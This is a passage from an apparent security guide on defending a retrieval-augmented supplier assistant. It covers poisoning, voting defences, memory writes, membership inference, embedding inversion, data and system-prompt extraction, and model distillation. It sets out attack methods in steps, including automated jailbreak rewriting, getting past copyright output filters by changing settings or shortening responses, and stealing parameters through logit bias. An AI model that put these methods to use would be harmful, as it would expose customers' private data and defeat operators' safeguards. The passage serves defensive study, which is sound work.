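Delayed ingestion, or quarantine, means holding new content for a while before the service uses it. Carlini and colleagues recommended it against malicious Wikipedia edits made just before a snapshot, since a delay gives volunteers time to revert them. It would also slow the operators who got fake brands into recommendations within hours. But waiting helps only if somebody is likely to correct the text in the meantime. Nobody will correct a pump maker's own page, and a patient attacker can register a domain months in advance.

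Delay also makes answers stale. A two-week quarantine on every page would leave the example service quoting old prices and stock levels, when current ones are much of what its customers pay for. The company could instead hold back only new domains, user-written pages and surprising claims such as recalls, and admit routine updates from known suppliers immediately. Delay does less harm to training data, because a small help-desk model loses little by learning from month-old tickets.

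### Voting over isolated passages

When a model reads ten passages together, one of them can discredit the other nine, as in the "outdated sources" attack. The service can prevent this by giving each passage to a separate model call and combining the answers by vote. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a defence of this type called RobustRAG, which splits the passages into independent groups. The example company already reads supplier pages separately to contain injections, so voting would add little to its costs.

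Isolating the passages from one another makes it possible to guarantee that a limited number of planted ones can't change the answer. Suppose the right answer would lead its nearest competitor by *m* votes if nothing were planted. Each planted passage can at most remove one vote from the right answer and add one to a false answer, so *k* planted passages reduce the lead by at most 2*k*, and the right answer still wins if *m* > 2*k*. For example, if all ten passages would have given the right answer, *m* is 10 and the vote withstands four planted passages.

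The guarantee assumes a limit on *k*, which the vote does not enforce. It also assumes that enough honest passages address the question. The table lists votes for the right answer first, then votes for the false one. In the middle column, every honest passage gives the right answer. In the last column, only three do, and the other honest passages are irrelevant and cast no vote.

| Planted passages (*k*) out of ten | All honest passages answer | Only three honest passages answer |
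|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–1, right | 3–1, right |
| 2 | 8–2, right | 3–2, right |
| 3 | 7–3, right | 3–3, tie |
| 4 | 6–4, right | 3–4, false |
| 5 | 5–5, tie | 3–5, false |
| 6 | 4–6, false | 3–6, false |

The last column is closer to what services face. Zhang and colleagues examined the top five passages for 50 ordinary questions and found that most questions had fewer than three passages that supported the correct answer. That may partly explain why Zhurekbay and colleagues found that every defence they tried, including voting, left some attacks working. Honest sources can also split their votes. If two dealers report nine weeks and two report ten, three planted pages that all report two weeks will win.

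The company can make *k* harder to raise by counting one vote per publisher instead of one per passage, so that the rival's dozen pages count once. To get four votes, the rival then needs four sites that appear independent, which is harder than putting four pages on one site but still feasible. Attackers can also fake corroboration. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) grades planted pages by sophistication, and those at the top level supply their own corroboration in the form of ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. Counting by publisher would give four votes to four sites that all cite the same invented certificate, even though they amount to one source.

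Voting lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack. When a question requires facts from two pages, such as which seal fits a pump and who stocks it, neither page alone contains the answer. The service has to split the question into steps and hold a vote on each.

### When few honest sources exist

Suppose a customer needs a seal for a discontinued pump, and the only honest information is on an old page of the manufacturer's site. One planted page would equal the honest evidence in number, and two would outnumber it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found the same weakness in AI agents for security work. When evidence is scarce, one plausible text can make up much of what the agent finds, so an attacker doesn't need to dominate the web. The most effective false claims were also the ones the agent was least able to check.

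The service can refuse to answer unless, say, four publishers agree. Two planted pages would then have no effect, but the customer would never get an answer about the seal. The two consensus filters that Luo and Chen tested reduced fake recommendations but also suppressed 52% to 79% of legitimate ones. Searches for rare parts and small suppliers would be affected most, and those are a good reason to use the assistant.

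It is better for the assistant to answer and show how thin the evidence is, with a note such as "one source, the manufacturer's site, last changed in 2019". For a claim that affects an order, the assistant can offer to email the supplier directly, with the customer's approval. Such checks removed most of the expected loss from poisoning in the earlier calculation, and a phone call to the manufacturer works however many pages a rival has planted. Asking the manufacturer fails if the manufacturer is lying, in which case a delivery clause in the contract is better protection than any software.

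### Write permissions on memory

A note in memory needs stricter rules than a passage in the index because the note can affect answers on unrelated subjects. The simplest rule is that only the user, and never text from a web page, can create a lasting note.

The buttons that Microsoft found get around this rule because the planted prompt arrives in the box where the user types. The service should therefore treat a prompt that came with a link as untrusted until the user has edited or confirmed it. It should also ask before saving anything and show the exact note. Most purchasing managers would find "Remember Acme Pumps as a trusted source?" odd enough to refuse. But people who see too many such questions will stop reading them, as with approvals for email.

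The company can reduce the number of questions by limiting what a note can contain. Fixed fields for currency, region and delivery address leave no room for a recommendation. For research that a customer wants to continue later, the assistant can save the address of a page instead of its claims and fetch the page again next time. A false claim then disappears from memory once the publisher corrects the page or the company blocks it. These limits make the assistant slower and sometimes make it seem forgetful. The company should ban notes shared between customers entirely, because one hostile user could use them to write to everybody's memory.

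### Rollback

Some planted content will get through, so the company needs a way to remove it. Suppose it learns that a page with a false recall notice has been in the index for forty days. Restoring the index from a copy made before the page was added would also discard about 1.3 million pages the crawler has fetched since. With provenance records, the company can delete just the passages from that publisher, along with any summaries and notes the assistant derived from them.

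Deletion doesn't correct the answers that customers have already received. If three customers a day asked about the pump (an invented rate), 120 answers may be wrong. The company can warn those customers only if it logged which passages supported each answer, and that log needs protection because it contains confidential questions.

Rolling back a model takes longer. The company has to keep every version of the training set and a copy of the model from before each round of training. When it finds bad tickets, it removes them and retrains from the last copy that wasn't trained on them. This may take hours for the small help-desk model, but it could cost millions for a large model trained from scratch. The company can't do it for the main model, because it bought that model rather than training it.

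The company may never learn that its model has a backdoor, because a backdoor changes the model's behavior only when somebody uses the trigger, and testers can't test for a trigger they don't know. Prevention therefore matters more for training data than for the index or the memory. The company could allow at most 20 tickets per customer in the training set. An attacker would then need 13 customer accounts to place 250 poisoned tickets. No experiment has shown that 250 is the minimum for fine-tuning a small model on tickets, so the cap makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the model, would reduce an attacker's influence further but make the model somewhat less accurate.

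## Protecting private data from inversion, membership inference and extraction

Support tickets can put customers' data at risk even if nobody has poisoned them, because a model trained on a ticket may later repeat it or reveal that it was in the training data. Noise and filters lower that risk, but it depends mostly on the company's earlier decision about where to put each private text. A text can reach an answer from a model's weights, the retrieval index, or the prompt, which is everything the model receives with one request.

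### Weights, index or prompt

An index stores each document as a separate entry, so ordinary software can check who is asking and exclude the entries that person may not read before searching. A model's weights can't be filtered this way. Training on a ticket slightly changes a great many parameters, every customer then uses those same parameters, and no record links a parameter to a ticket. The company can instruct the small model to keep tickets confidential, but the model may still reveal them. Training a separate model for each customer would keep their tickets apart, but it would cost much more, and most customers file too few tickets to train on.

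Software builds a new prompt for each request and chooses what goes into it. Since the model can repeat anything it receives, the company should assume the user can read the whole prompt, and include only what that user is allowed to see.

| Data in the example service | Best place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, price lists, draft tenders | Index, under the owner's access rules | The assistant needs the exact wording, but for one customer only |
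| Solutions found in support tickets | Help articles that staff write from the tickets | The help-desk model needs the solution and has no use for names or prices |
| The company's instructions | Prompt | A customer who reads them gains little |
| Passwords and access keys | None of the three | The software that carries out tool calls can add them |

The second row would change the present design, in which the small model trains on raw tickets. One employee could turn forty tickets about the same failed login into a single article, which would remove most of the private text before any attack. Writing articles takes staff time, and rare problems may never get one. If the company keeps training on raw tickets, it needs to know how much an attacker could learn from the trained model.

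### How a membership test works

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to tell whether the model was trained on it. The attacker computes a score for the record and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold. A simple score uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the record's words. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other text, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.

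The threshold determines the true positive rate, which is the share of members that the test identifies, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. But an attacker who wants to act on the result needs few false positives, and a test with a good AUC can be useless at low false positive rates. A security evaluation should therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

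The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the candidates are members. For example, a hypothetical attacker might test 100,000 candidate records with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | 1% of candidates are members | Half are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly identified | 50 of 1,000 | 2,500 of 50,000 |
| Non-members wrongly identified | 99 of 99,000 | 50 of 50,000 |
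| Chance that a positive result is right | 34% | 98% |

So a positive result is weak evidence for an attacker searching through thousands of records, but strong evidence for one who already has good reason to suspect a particular record, such as a pump maker that knows its competitor sent this customer a quotation last week. Either attacker learns very little from a negative result, because the test misses 95% of members.

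### Strong attacks on training data

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker with nearly every advantage. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack it uses, the attacker trains 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of text, so about half of them have seen any given record. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on that record fits better with the losses of the models that saw it or of those that did not. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each.

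The attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size. The attack worked better when a model was trained on the same text repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Even the attack's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 records that scored highest on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members of the training set. Half of all candidates in this experiment were members. If only 1% had been, a positive result at the same threshold would have been right about 2.4% of the time. Many individual verdicts could also flip when the researchers retrained the model on the data in a different order.

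An outsider would do worse against the example service, because the attack needs the model's exact loss on a record and many reference models that resemble the target, and the company's API returns only text. Still, these results don't show that the support tickets are safe. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, which is closer to the conditions in which the attack improved, and Hayes and colleagues found that records seen late in training were more exposed. Their largest model is also tiny by current standards, and risk did not rise steadily with size in their main experiment, so the results don't support a firm prediction for larger models.

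### Membership tests on the index

Membership is much easier to detect in a retrieval index than in training data. A training record changes the model's weights only slightly, and its effect is mixed with that of millions of others, whereas an indexed document goes into the model's input word for word whenever the retriever selects it, so the answers can contain facts that appear nowhere else. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited this with ordinary-looking questions in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On the example service, a pump maker with a copy of a competitor's quotation would carry out the attack as follows.

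1. A language model reads the quotation and writes thirty yes-or-no questions that it answers, each with a short description of the subject so that the retriever finds the right document.
2. A second model answers the questions with the quotation in front of it.
3. The pump maker puts the questions to the assistant and scores how well the answers agree.
4. It compares the score with those of similar documents that it knows are not in the index.

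Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reduced the number of questions the attack needs by making them open-ended. Their attack splits each answer into sentences and uses a small model to check whether the document implies any of them. A question gains a point if the document implies at least one sentence and loses a point if the assistant says it doesn't know. When the researchers switched retrieval off, the attack's AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, so the signal came from the retrieved document rather than from hints in the questions.

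| | Naseh and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per document | 30, yes or no | 5, open-ended |
| AUC | 0.93 to 0.995 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| True positives at 1% false positives | 26% to 91% | 31% to 91% |

The ranges cover four small open models and three collections of scientific and medical texts. Nguyen and colleagues report that their attack beats the earlier one, but they limited the earlier one to five questions as well. With so few questions, it found no members at a 1% false positive rate in almost every setting, probably because a model can guess five yes-or-no answers without the document. With its full thirty questions, the earlier attack does about as well as the newer one, but the two papers used different retrievers, so their results don't show which is better. In practice, the newer attack's five questions are harder to notice than thirty. Neither attack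 is expensive, and Naseh and colleagues put theirs at less than two cents per document.

If the pump maker thinks there is an even chance that the quotation is on file, a positive result at these rates would be right 96% to 99% of the time. But the attack needs a document long and specific enough to yield distinctive questions, and similar documents in the index cause false alarms. A manufacturer's quotations may share most of their text, so the questions would have to be about prices and dates.

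Filters on incoming questions are a poor defence because the attack questions look normal. A detector built on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of the questions in the attack by Naseh and colleagues. It flagged over 90% of the prompts in five of six earlier attacks, most of which openly told the model to repeat its context or asked whether a text was in it. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for questions unusually close to a single document. It caught more of their questions but raised false alarms on up to 88% of harmless ones. Rewording questions, reordering results and adding noise to answers did little to weaken their attack on the largest model they tested, where the AUC stayed around 0.90.

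### From inverted classifiers to inverted embeddings

Model inversion began with classifiers. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using a person's name and the model's confidence scores. The method worked because each class was a single person, so a typical member of the class looked like that person. A class such as "pump supplier" does not represent a single person, so reconstructing a typical member would not reveal an individual in this way.

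Embeddings revived the threat because each one represents a particular text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, embed the guess, compare the two embeddings and correct the guess, repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly two short sentences) exactly. It recovered longer passages less exactly, but an attacker looking for a price or a name doesn't need every word.

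That attack requires access to the embedding model, but keeping the model secret offers only limited protection. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any matching pairs of texts to learn from, and then inferred sensitive information about the original documents. The translation works because different models arrange texts by meaning in roughly similar ways. It loses detail, so inferring that a passage concerns a tender for pumps is easier than recovering the exact bid.

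The example company should therefore treat a copied vector database as a leak of the documents themselves, and tell the affected customers. It should encrypt embeddings, restrict and log access to them, and delete them together with the text. Zhou and colleagues encrypt both text and embeddings in storage for this reason. Their system has to decrypt them before searching, so encryption protects a stolen disk or backup but does little against an intruder in the running service. Encryption is still cheap enough to be worth having, even though the company put its expected loss from inversion at only €8,000 a year.

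### Making an index recite its documents

Unlike a membership test, data extraction doesn't require the attacker to already have a document. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides such an attack into three parts: an instruction to repeat the retrieved text, a jailbreak that gets the model to comply, and a trigger that makes the retriever return documents the attacker hasn't seen.

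Their own attack automates the last two. One language model rewrites the jailbreak while another scores the results, starting with weakly protected models and reusing what works on better protected ones. To find new documents, the attack first sends random pieces of ordinary text. When one retrieves a document, the attack mixes phrases from that document with new material to retrieve similar ones. On the example service, an attacker who retrieved one draft tender by chance could use its vocabulary to find the others.

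The researchers tested four models on indexes built from company emails and medical conversations. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their attack extracted 35% of the data in one index, while every earlier attack they tried extracted nothing. A simple instruction not to disclose documents often stopped the earlier attacks completely, but it did not stop this one. Retrieving only documents above a certain similarity to the question helped somewhat, but also prevented some useful answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may refuse more often. The attack depends on the retriever searching documents the attacker has no right to read, which the operator can prevent regardless of how the model behaves.

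A similar request can expose hidden instructions. Naseh and colleagues tested their detectors on attacks including one that tells the model to copy all the text before a certain sentence, which usually includes the system prompt because it comes first. The company can search outgoing answers for the exact words of its system prompt, but a user can evade the search by asking for a translation or for one line at a time. Keeping anything valuable out of the prompt is more reliable. For example, a leaked instruction never to offer more than 12% off a subscription (an invented figure) would reveal the company's negotiating position. Ordinary code can enforce the same limit after the model proposes a price.

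### Recovering books from production models

Commercial models have refusals and output filters that can keep them from reproducing memorised training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards stop people from extracting long texts. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book and an instruction to continue it verbatim. If a model refused, they tried up to 10,000 variations of the instruction's spelling and layout until one worked. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it to continue.

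The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, to exclude chance resemblance. They also tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and as expected, no model could continue it. The table shows their most successful runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Variations needed to start | Cost of the continuation |
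|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank their safety. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, but even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words.

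This evidence seems to conflict with a result from Hayes and colleagues. They took the 713 correctly identified members mentioned above and estimated how likely the model was to complete each one, given its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest text to extract had a chance of only about one in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference had therefore identified texts that the model would almost never reproduce.

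Repetition probably explains part of the difference. Copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised. An ordinary web page may occur only once. A support ticket is more like that page than the novel, provided that it appears only once in the training set. Model size must matter too, since the production models are vastly larger than one with 140 million parameters.

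### Access checks before retrieval

Checking access before the search defeats both the membership tests and the extraction of other customers' documents. If the assistant never searches other customers' files when answering the pump maker, its answers will be the same whether or not those files include the quotation, however many questions the pump maker asks.

The service should narrow the index to documents the user may read before it ranks passages. If it instead finds the ten best passages in the whole index and then deletes six that the user may not read, the user gets a less complete answer, and the gap is a clue that other customers hold matching documents. In the design by Zhou and colleagues, the system checks the user's identity, opens that user's private store, joins it with the public store and only then looks for the closest passages. Someone who fails the check can search only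 public material.

An operator can separate tenants, the customer organisations that share a service, by labelling every passage in one index with its owner or by giving each customer a separate index. Labels are cheaper, but if a programmer forgets to filter a single query by owner, it exposes every customer's data. With separate indexes, that mistake is more likely to return nothing. The example company can keep its crawled pages in one public index and search it alongside the customer's own.

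In the earlier estimates, a fault in the access rules raised the expected loss from data extraction from €100,000 to €500,000 a year. For this service, a separation that prevents such a fault is therefore worth up to €400,000 a year, far more than any other defence against these three attacks.

Several details can undo the separation:

- The software must take the user's identity from the login and never from the conversation, or "I work for the other company" becomes an attack.
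- An API key identifies a client firm, which may have hundreds of users with different rights. The client has to pass on each user's identity, or the key should open only documents that all its users may read.
- Caches, summaries and memory notes need the same restrictions as the documents behind them. A stored answer to one customer's question must not serve another customer.
- People change jobs. If the index copied the access rights of a draft tender in March, someone who left the project in April may still be able to find it. The service should check sensitive documents against the customer's current list of rights at the time of the question.

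Access checks can't protect a document from a user who is allowed to read it, or from an instruction on a web page that hijacks that user's session. Egress control has to handle hijacked sessions. Access checks also don't protect the tickets in the small model's weights.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

If repetition makes memorisation more likely, removing duplicates from the training data is a simple way to reduce it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised text about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy.

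Tickets contain more repetition than they seem to. Every reply in an email thread may quote the whole conversation above it, and a customer's signature, with name and telephone number, appears under each message. A check for identical tickets would miss this repetition because no two tickets are the same. The company has to look for repeated passages within and across tickets and keep one copy of each, or none if the passage is a signature.

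The company should also replace names, addresses, contract numbers and prices with neutral placeholders. Software easily finds standard formats such as email addresses but misses facts that identify somebody only in context. For example, "the only shipyard in town that still uses your old pump" may identify the customer without naming it. Placeholders remove almost nothing useful from the help-desk model's training data, because its answers don't depend on who had the failed login. Both measures are worth taking before every training run. However, nobody can predict how much they will lower the risk, so they don't justify training on texts that the company could leave out.

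### Limits on verbatim output

A filter can block answers that reproduce stored text word for word, but the book experiments show how such filters fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned empty responses with a notice about reciting copyrighted material until Ahmed and colleagues changed some settings and asked it to continue without citation metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused when allowed 1,000 tokens per response, but not when limited to 250, and the shorter responses still added up to a book.

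The company can protect its tickets better because it holds the exact training text. It can compare that text with the small model's answers across a whole conversation and across a user's recent sessions. It can then withhold any run of fifteen words (an invented limit) that matches another customer's ticket. Boilerplate such as "please restart the application and try again" has to be exempt. An attacker can still ask for a paraphrase or a translation, which a word-for-word comparison will miss.

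For indexed documents, a general ban on verbatim text would do more harm than good. A customer who asks about the penalty clause in its own contract needs the exact wording, and a paraphrase could mislead. The filter is worth its small overhead as a second barrier around the ticket-trained model. Repeated triggers may also indicate an attack, since an ordinary user has little reason to cause them.

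### What differential privacy guarantees

Everything so far that protects data in the weights may fail against a better attack. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Arzanipour and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised procedure *M*, here the training of a model, is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *X* and *X*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

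P[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · P[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*. Training usually achieves this by working out how each record would change the model, shrinking any change above a fixed size, adding the changes together and adding enough random noise to hide any single one.

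The definition limits how well any membership test can perform. If *δ* is negligible, the attacker's odds that a record is a member can rise by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, and the true positive rate can be at most *e*^*ε* times the false positive rate. With *ε* = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so an attacker who starts out 1% sure (odds of 1 to 99) can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 99, or about 7%.

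| *ε* | Factor *e*^*ε* | Highest certainty from 1% | Highest certainty from 50% | Most true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% | Almost no limit |

The hypothetical test from earlier has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 50. No test can achieve that ratio against a model trained with *ε* below 3.9, the natural logarithm of 50. At *ε* = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to be nearly certain that a record was in the training data, although real attacks usually fall well short of this limit.

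The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the company protects each ticket with *ε* = 2 and a customer has filed twenty, the guarantee for that customer's tickets as a group weakens to *ε* = 40, which is effectively no protection. To protect customers, the company has to treat all of a customer's tickets as a single record, which requires more noise.

The guarantee also doesn't suit an index that returns whole documents. Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding noise to the retriever's relevance scores, and state that this satisfies the definition. But the probability of returning a document that isn't in the index is zero, so the definition requires that the probability of returning it when it is in the index be at most *e*^*ε* · 0 + *δ* = *δ*. A retriever that met this condition would almost never find the customer's contract. Differential privacy can work for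 answers that summarise many documents, such as an average delivery time across hundreds of orders, where no single document should affect the result much. Access checks are more suitable for a question about one contract.

### The cost in quality

The noise that hides a single record also hides rare but useful facts. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, shows how much performance a language model can lose when it is trained entirely with this noise. Google trained its one billion parameters from scratch with *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of about one in ten billion. In Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google also prompted the model with the beginnings of training texts and found no detectable memorisation.

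One record in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its training protects a private fact that appears in one sequence, but the model can still learn one that appears in many. A model trained on raw web pages could therefore learn a person's address if fifty sites had published it.

Noise would affect the quality of the example company's answers differently, because the company would add it only while fine-tuning. A model already trained on general text has less to learn from the tickets, but there are also fewer examples to average out the noise, and fewer still when all of a customer's tickets count as one record. The company can measure the effect by training the small model twice, with and without noise, and comparing the two versions' answers to tickets that were not used to train either.

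It probably shouldn't pay much for differential privacy. The expected loss from membership inference was €10,000 a year, and most of that concerned quotations in the index, which noise in training does not protect. Writing help articles from the tickets would remove more private text and leave the model's answers as good as before. Differential privacy becomes worthwhile when a model has to learn from private records that nobody can rewrite or clean, the records come from many people, and revealing that a person's record was in the training set would harm that person. Messages from patients to a clinic that treats a single disease would meet all three conditions, and knowing that a patient's message was in the training set would reveal the diagnosis.

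## Limiting model copying and resource exhaustion

Access checks protect customers' documents, but they don't stop an API client from training a competing model on the answers to thousands of ordinary questions, or an attacker from making each answer far more expensive to produce. Both attacks work because a request costs the attacker less than the company spends on the answer, or less than the answer is worth. OWASP groups them under "unbounded consumption". According to Infosecurity Magazine, this entry covers the disrupted service, unsustainable bills and model cloning that become possible when an application doesn't adequately limit its use.

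Such limits work much better against resource exhaustion than against model copying, because someone copying a model can send requests that look like other users' and use the same amount of resources.

### Recovering parameters with linear algebra

The most literal way to copy a model is to recover its parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for the last layer of two OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission.

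That layer performs a multiplication. For a prompt *p*, the earlier layers produce a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*p*), and the last layer turns it into one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*).

*W* is a table of parameters with *l* rows and *h* columns, and *h* is much smaller than *l*. In LLaMA 7B, a model with public weights, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000.

Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns. If there were three tokens and *h* were 2, all possible lists would lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, so a third list would never add a new direction. An attacker who collects lists for more than *h* random prompts can find *h* by counting the independent directions in them. A standard decomposition of the same lists gives *W* · *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, so the attacker has the whole last layer except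 for a change of coordinates.

The APIs of the time returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could combine the two features to reconstruct the scores of all the other tokens.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
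| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct. But the last layer contains only a small share of a model's parameters, about 131 million in LLaMA 7B, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers, and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered.

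OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack. Removing logit bias would have been the simplest defence, but developers use it to control a model's output. Providers can instead prevent customers from using logit bias and viewing probabilities in the same request, which keeps both features and makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

The example company's API returns only text, so this attack doesn't work on it. The company should also avoid returning embeddings. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that small models can learn to imitate the commercial embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere accurately and at low cost. A pump maker with an imitation of the assistant's embedding model could privately test which wording ranks highest and then publish that wording.

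### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Attackers can distill a model using only its answers, without exploiting a flaw in the API. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's output. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

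OpenAI made its own disclosure on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract a model's reasoning, the hidden working it produces before an answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the main counts and figures for a separate Moonshot operation that Anthropic reported. The averages in the last column are calculated from the companies' figures.

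| Accuser | Accused | Period | Accounts | Requests | Average per account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million | About 43,000 | The Straits Times |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 | Tom's Hardware |
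| OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | 24 and 25 July 2026 | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 | Tom's Hardware |

A limit on each account does little because the requests are spread across so many accounts. In the ten-day Moonshot operation, accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, less than a busy purchasing manager might send. Even at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, nearly three million requests a day averaged fewer than 860 per account.

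The companies say they found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic. It linked accounts to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and it compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the firm's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI started from a pattern in the prompts, and the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation led to a related cluster of more than 15,000 users.

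The operators in OpenAI's case wanted the reasoning because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request. The operators took that copy from one conversation, put it into another, and asked a model there to write out the reasoning. Independent researchers had found a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers' attack stopped working after the providers responded.

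Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers access to models more than copying. It describes hacking groups that use ready-made software to register premium accounts automatically, pass text-message identity checks, and pool many accounts behind one address. The report doesn't count distillation queries. Anthropic describes similar networks, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

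All these figures are the companies' own claims, and outsiders can't check them without the logs. The companies also compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns in its post to argue for export controls on chips. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI also counted attempts without giving a success rate. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

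The US government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the list may be wrong. There is better evidence that large campaigns exist than that any particular model was distilled from another.

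### What a company that rents its model can still lose

An organisation that rents a model through an API has no model weights to lose, but others can still copy the work it has built on top. The example assistant's value lies partly in how it chooses sources, extracts delivery times and compares suppliers. A client that trains a model on enough of its comparisons gets the benefit of that work without repeating it.

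The assistant can also reveal how it works. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers try to map tool descriptions, permission rules and workflow logic, among other things. Akamai, the security company where Meiri works, studied more than 170 assistants and found that an assistant might refuse a direct request for sensitive data but still describe its tools and limits. Akamai sells a product that detects such probing, so it benefits when customers take the danger seriously. A competitor would still find a good description of the workflow useful, and could rent the same underlying model to run it.

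The example company could also lose access to its supplier. If an API client uses the assistant to distil the main model, the requests reach the supplier under the company's name. The supplier may then suspend the company's account for violating its terms, which would stop the service for every customer. The company therefore has a reason to look for copying even when the copied abilities belong to someone else.

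### Floods and oversized requests

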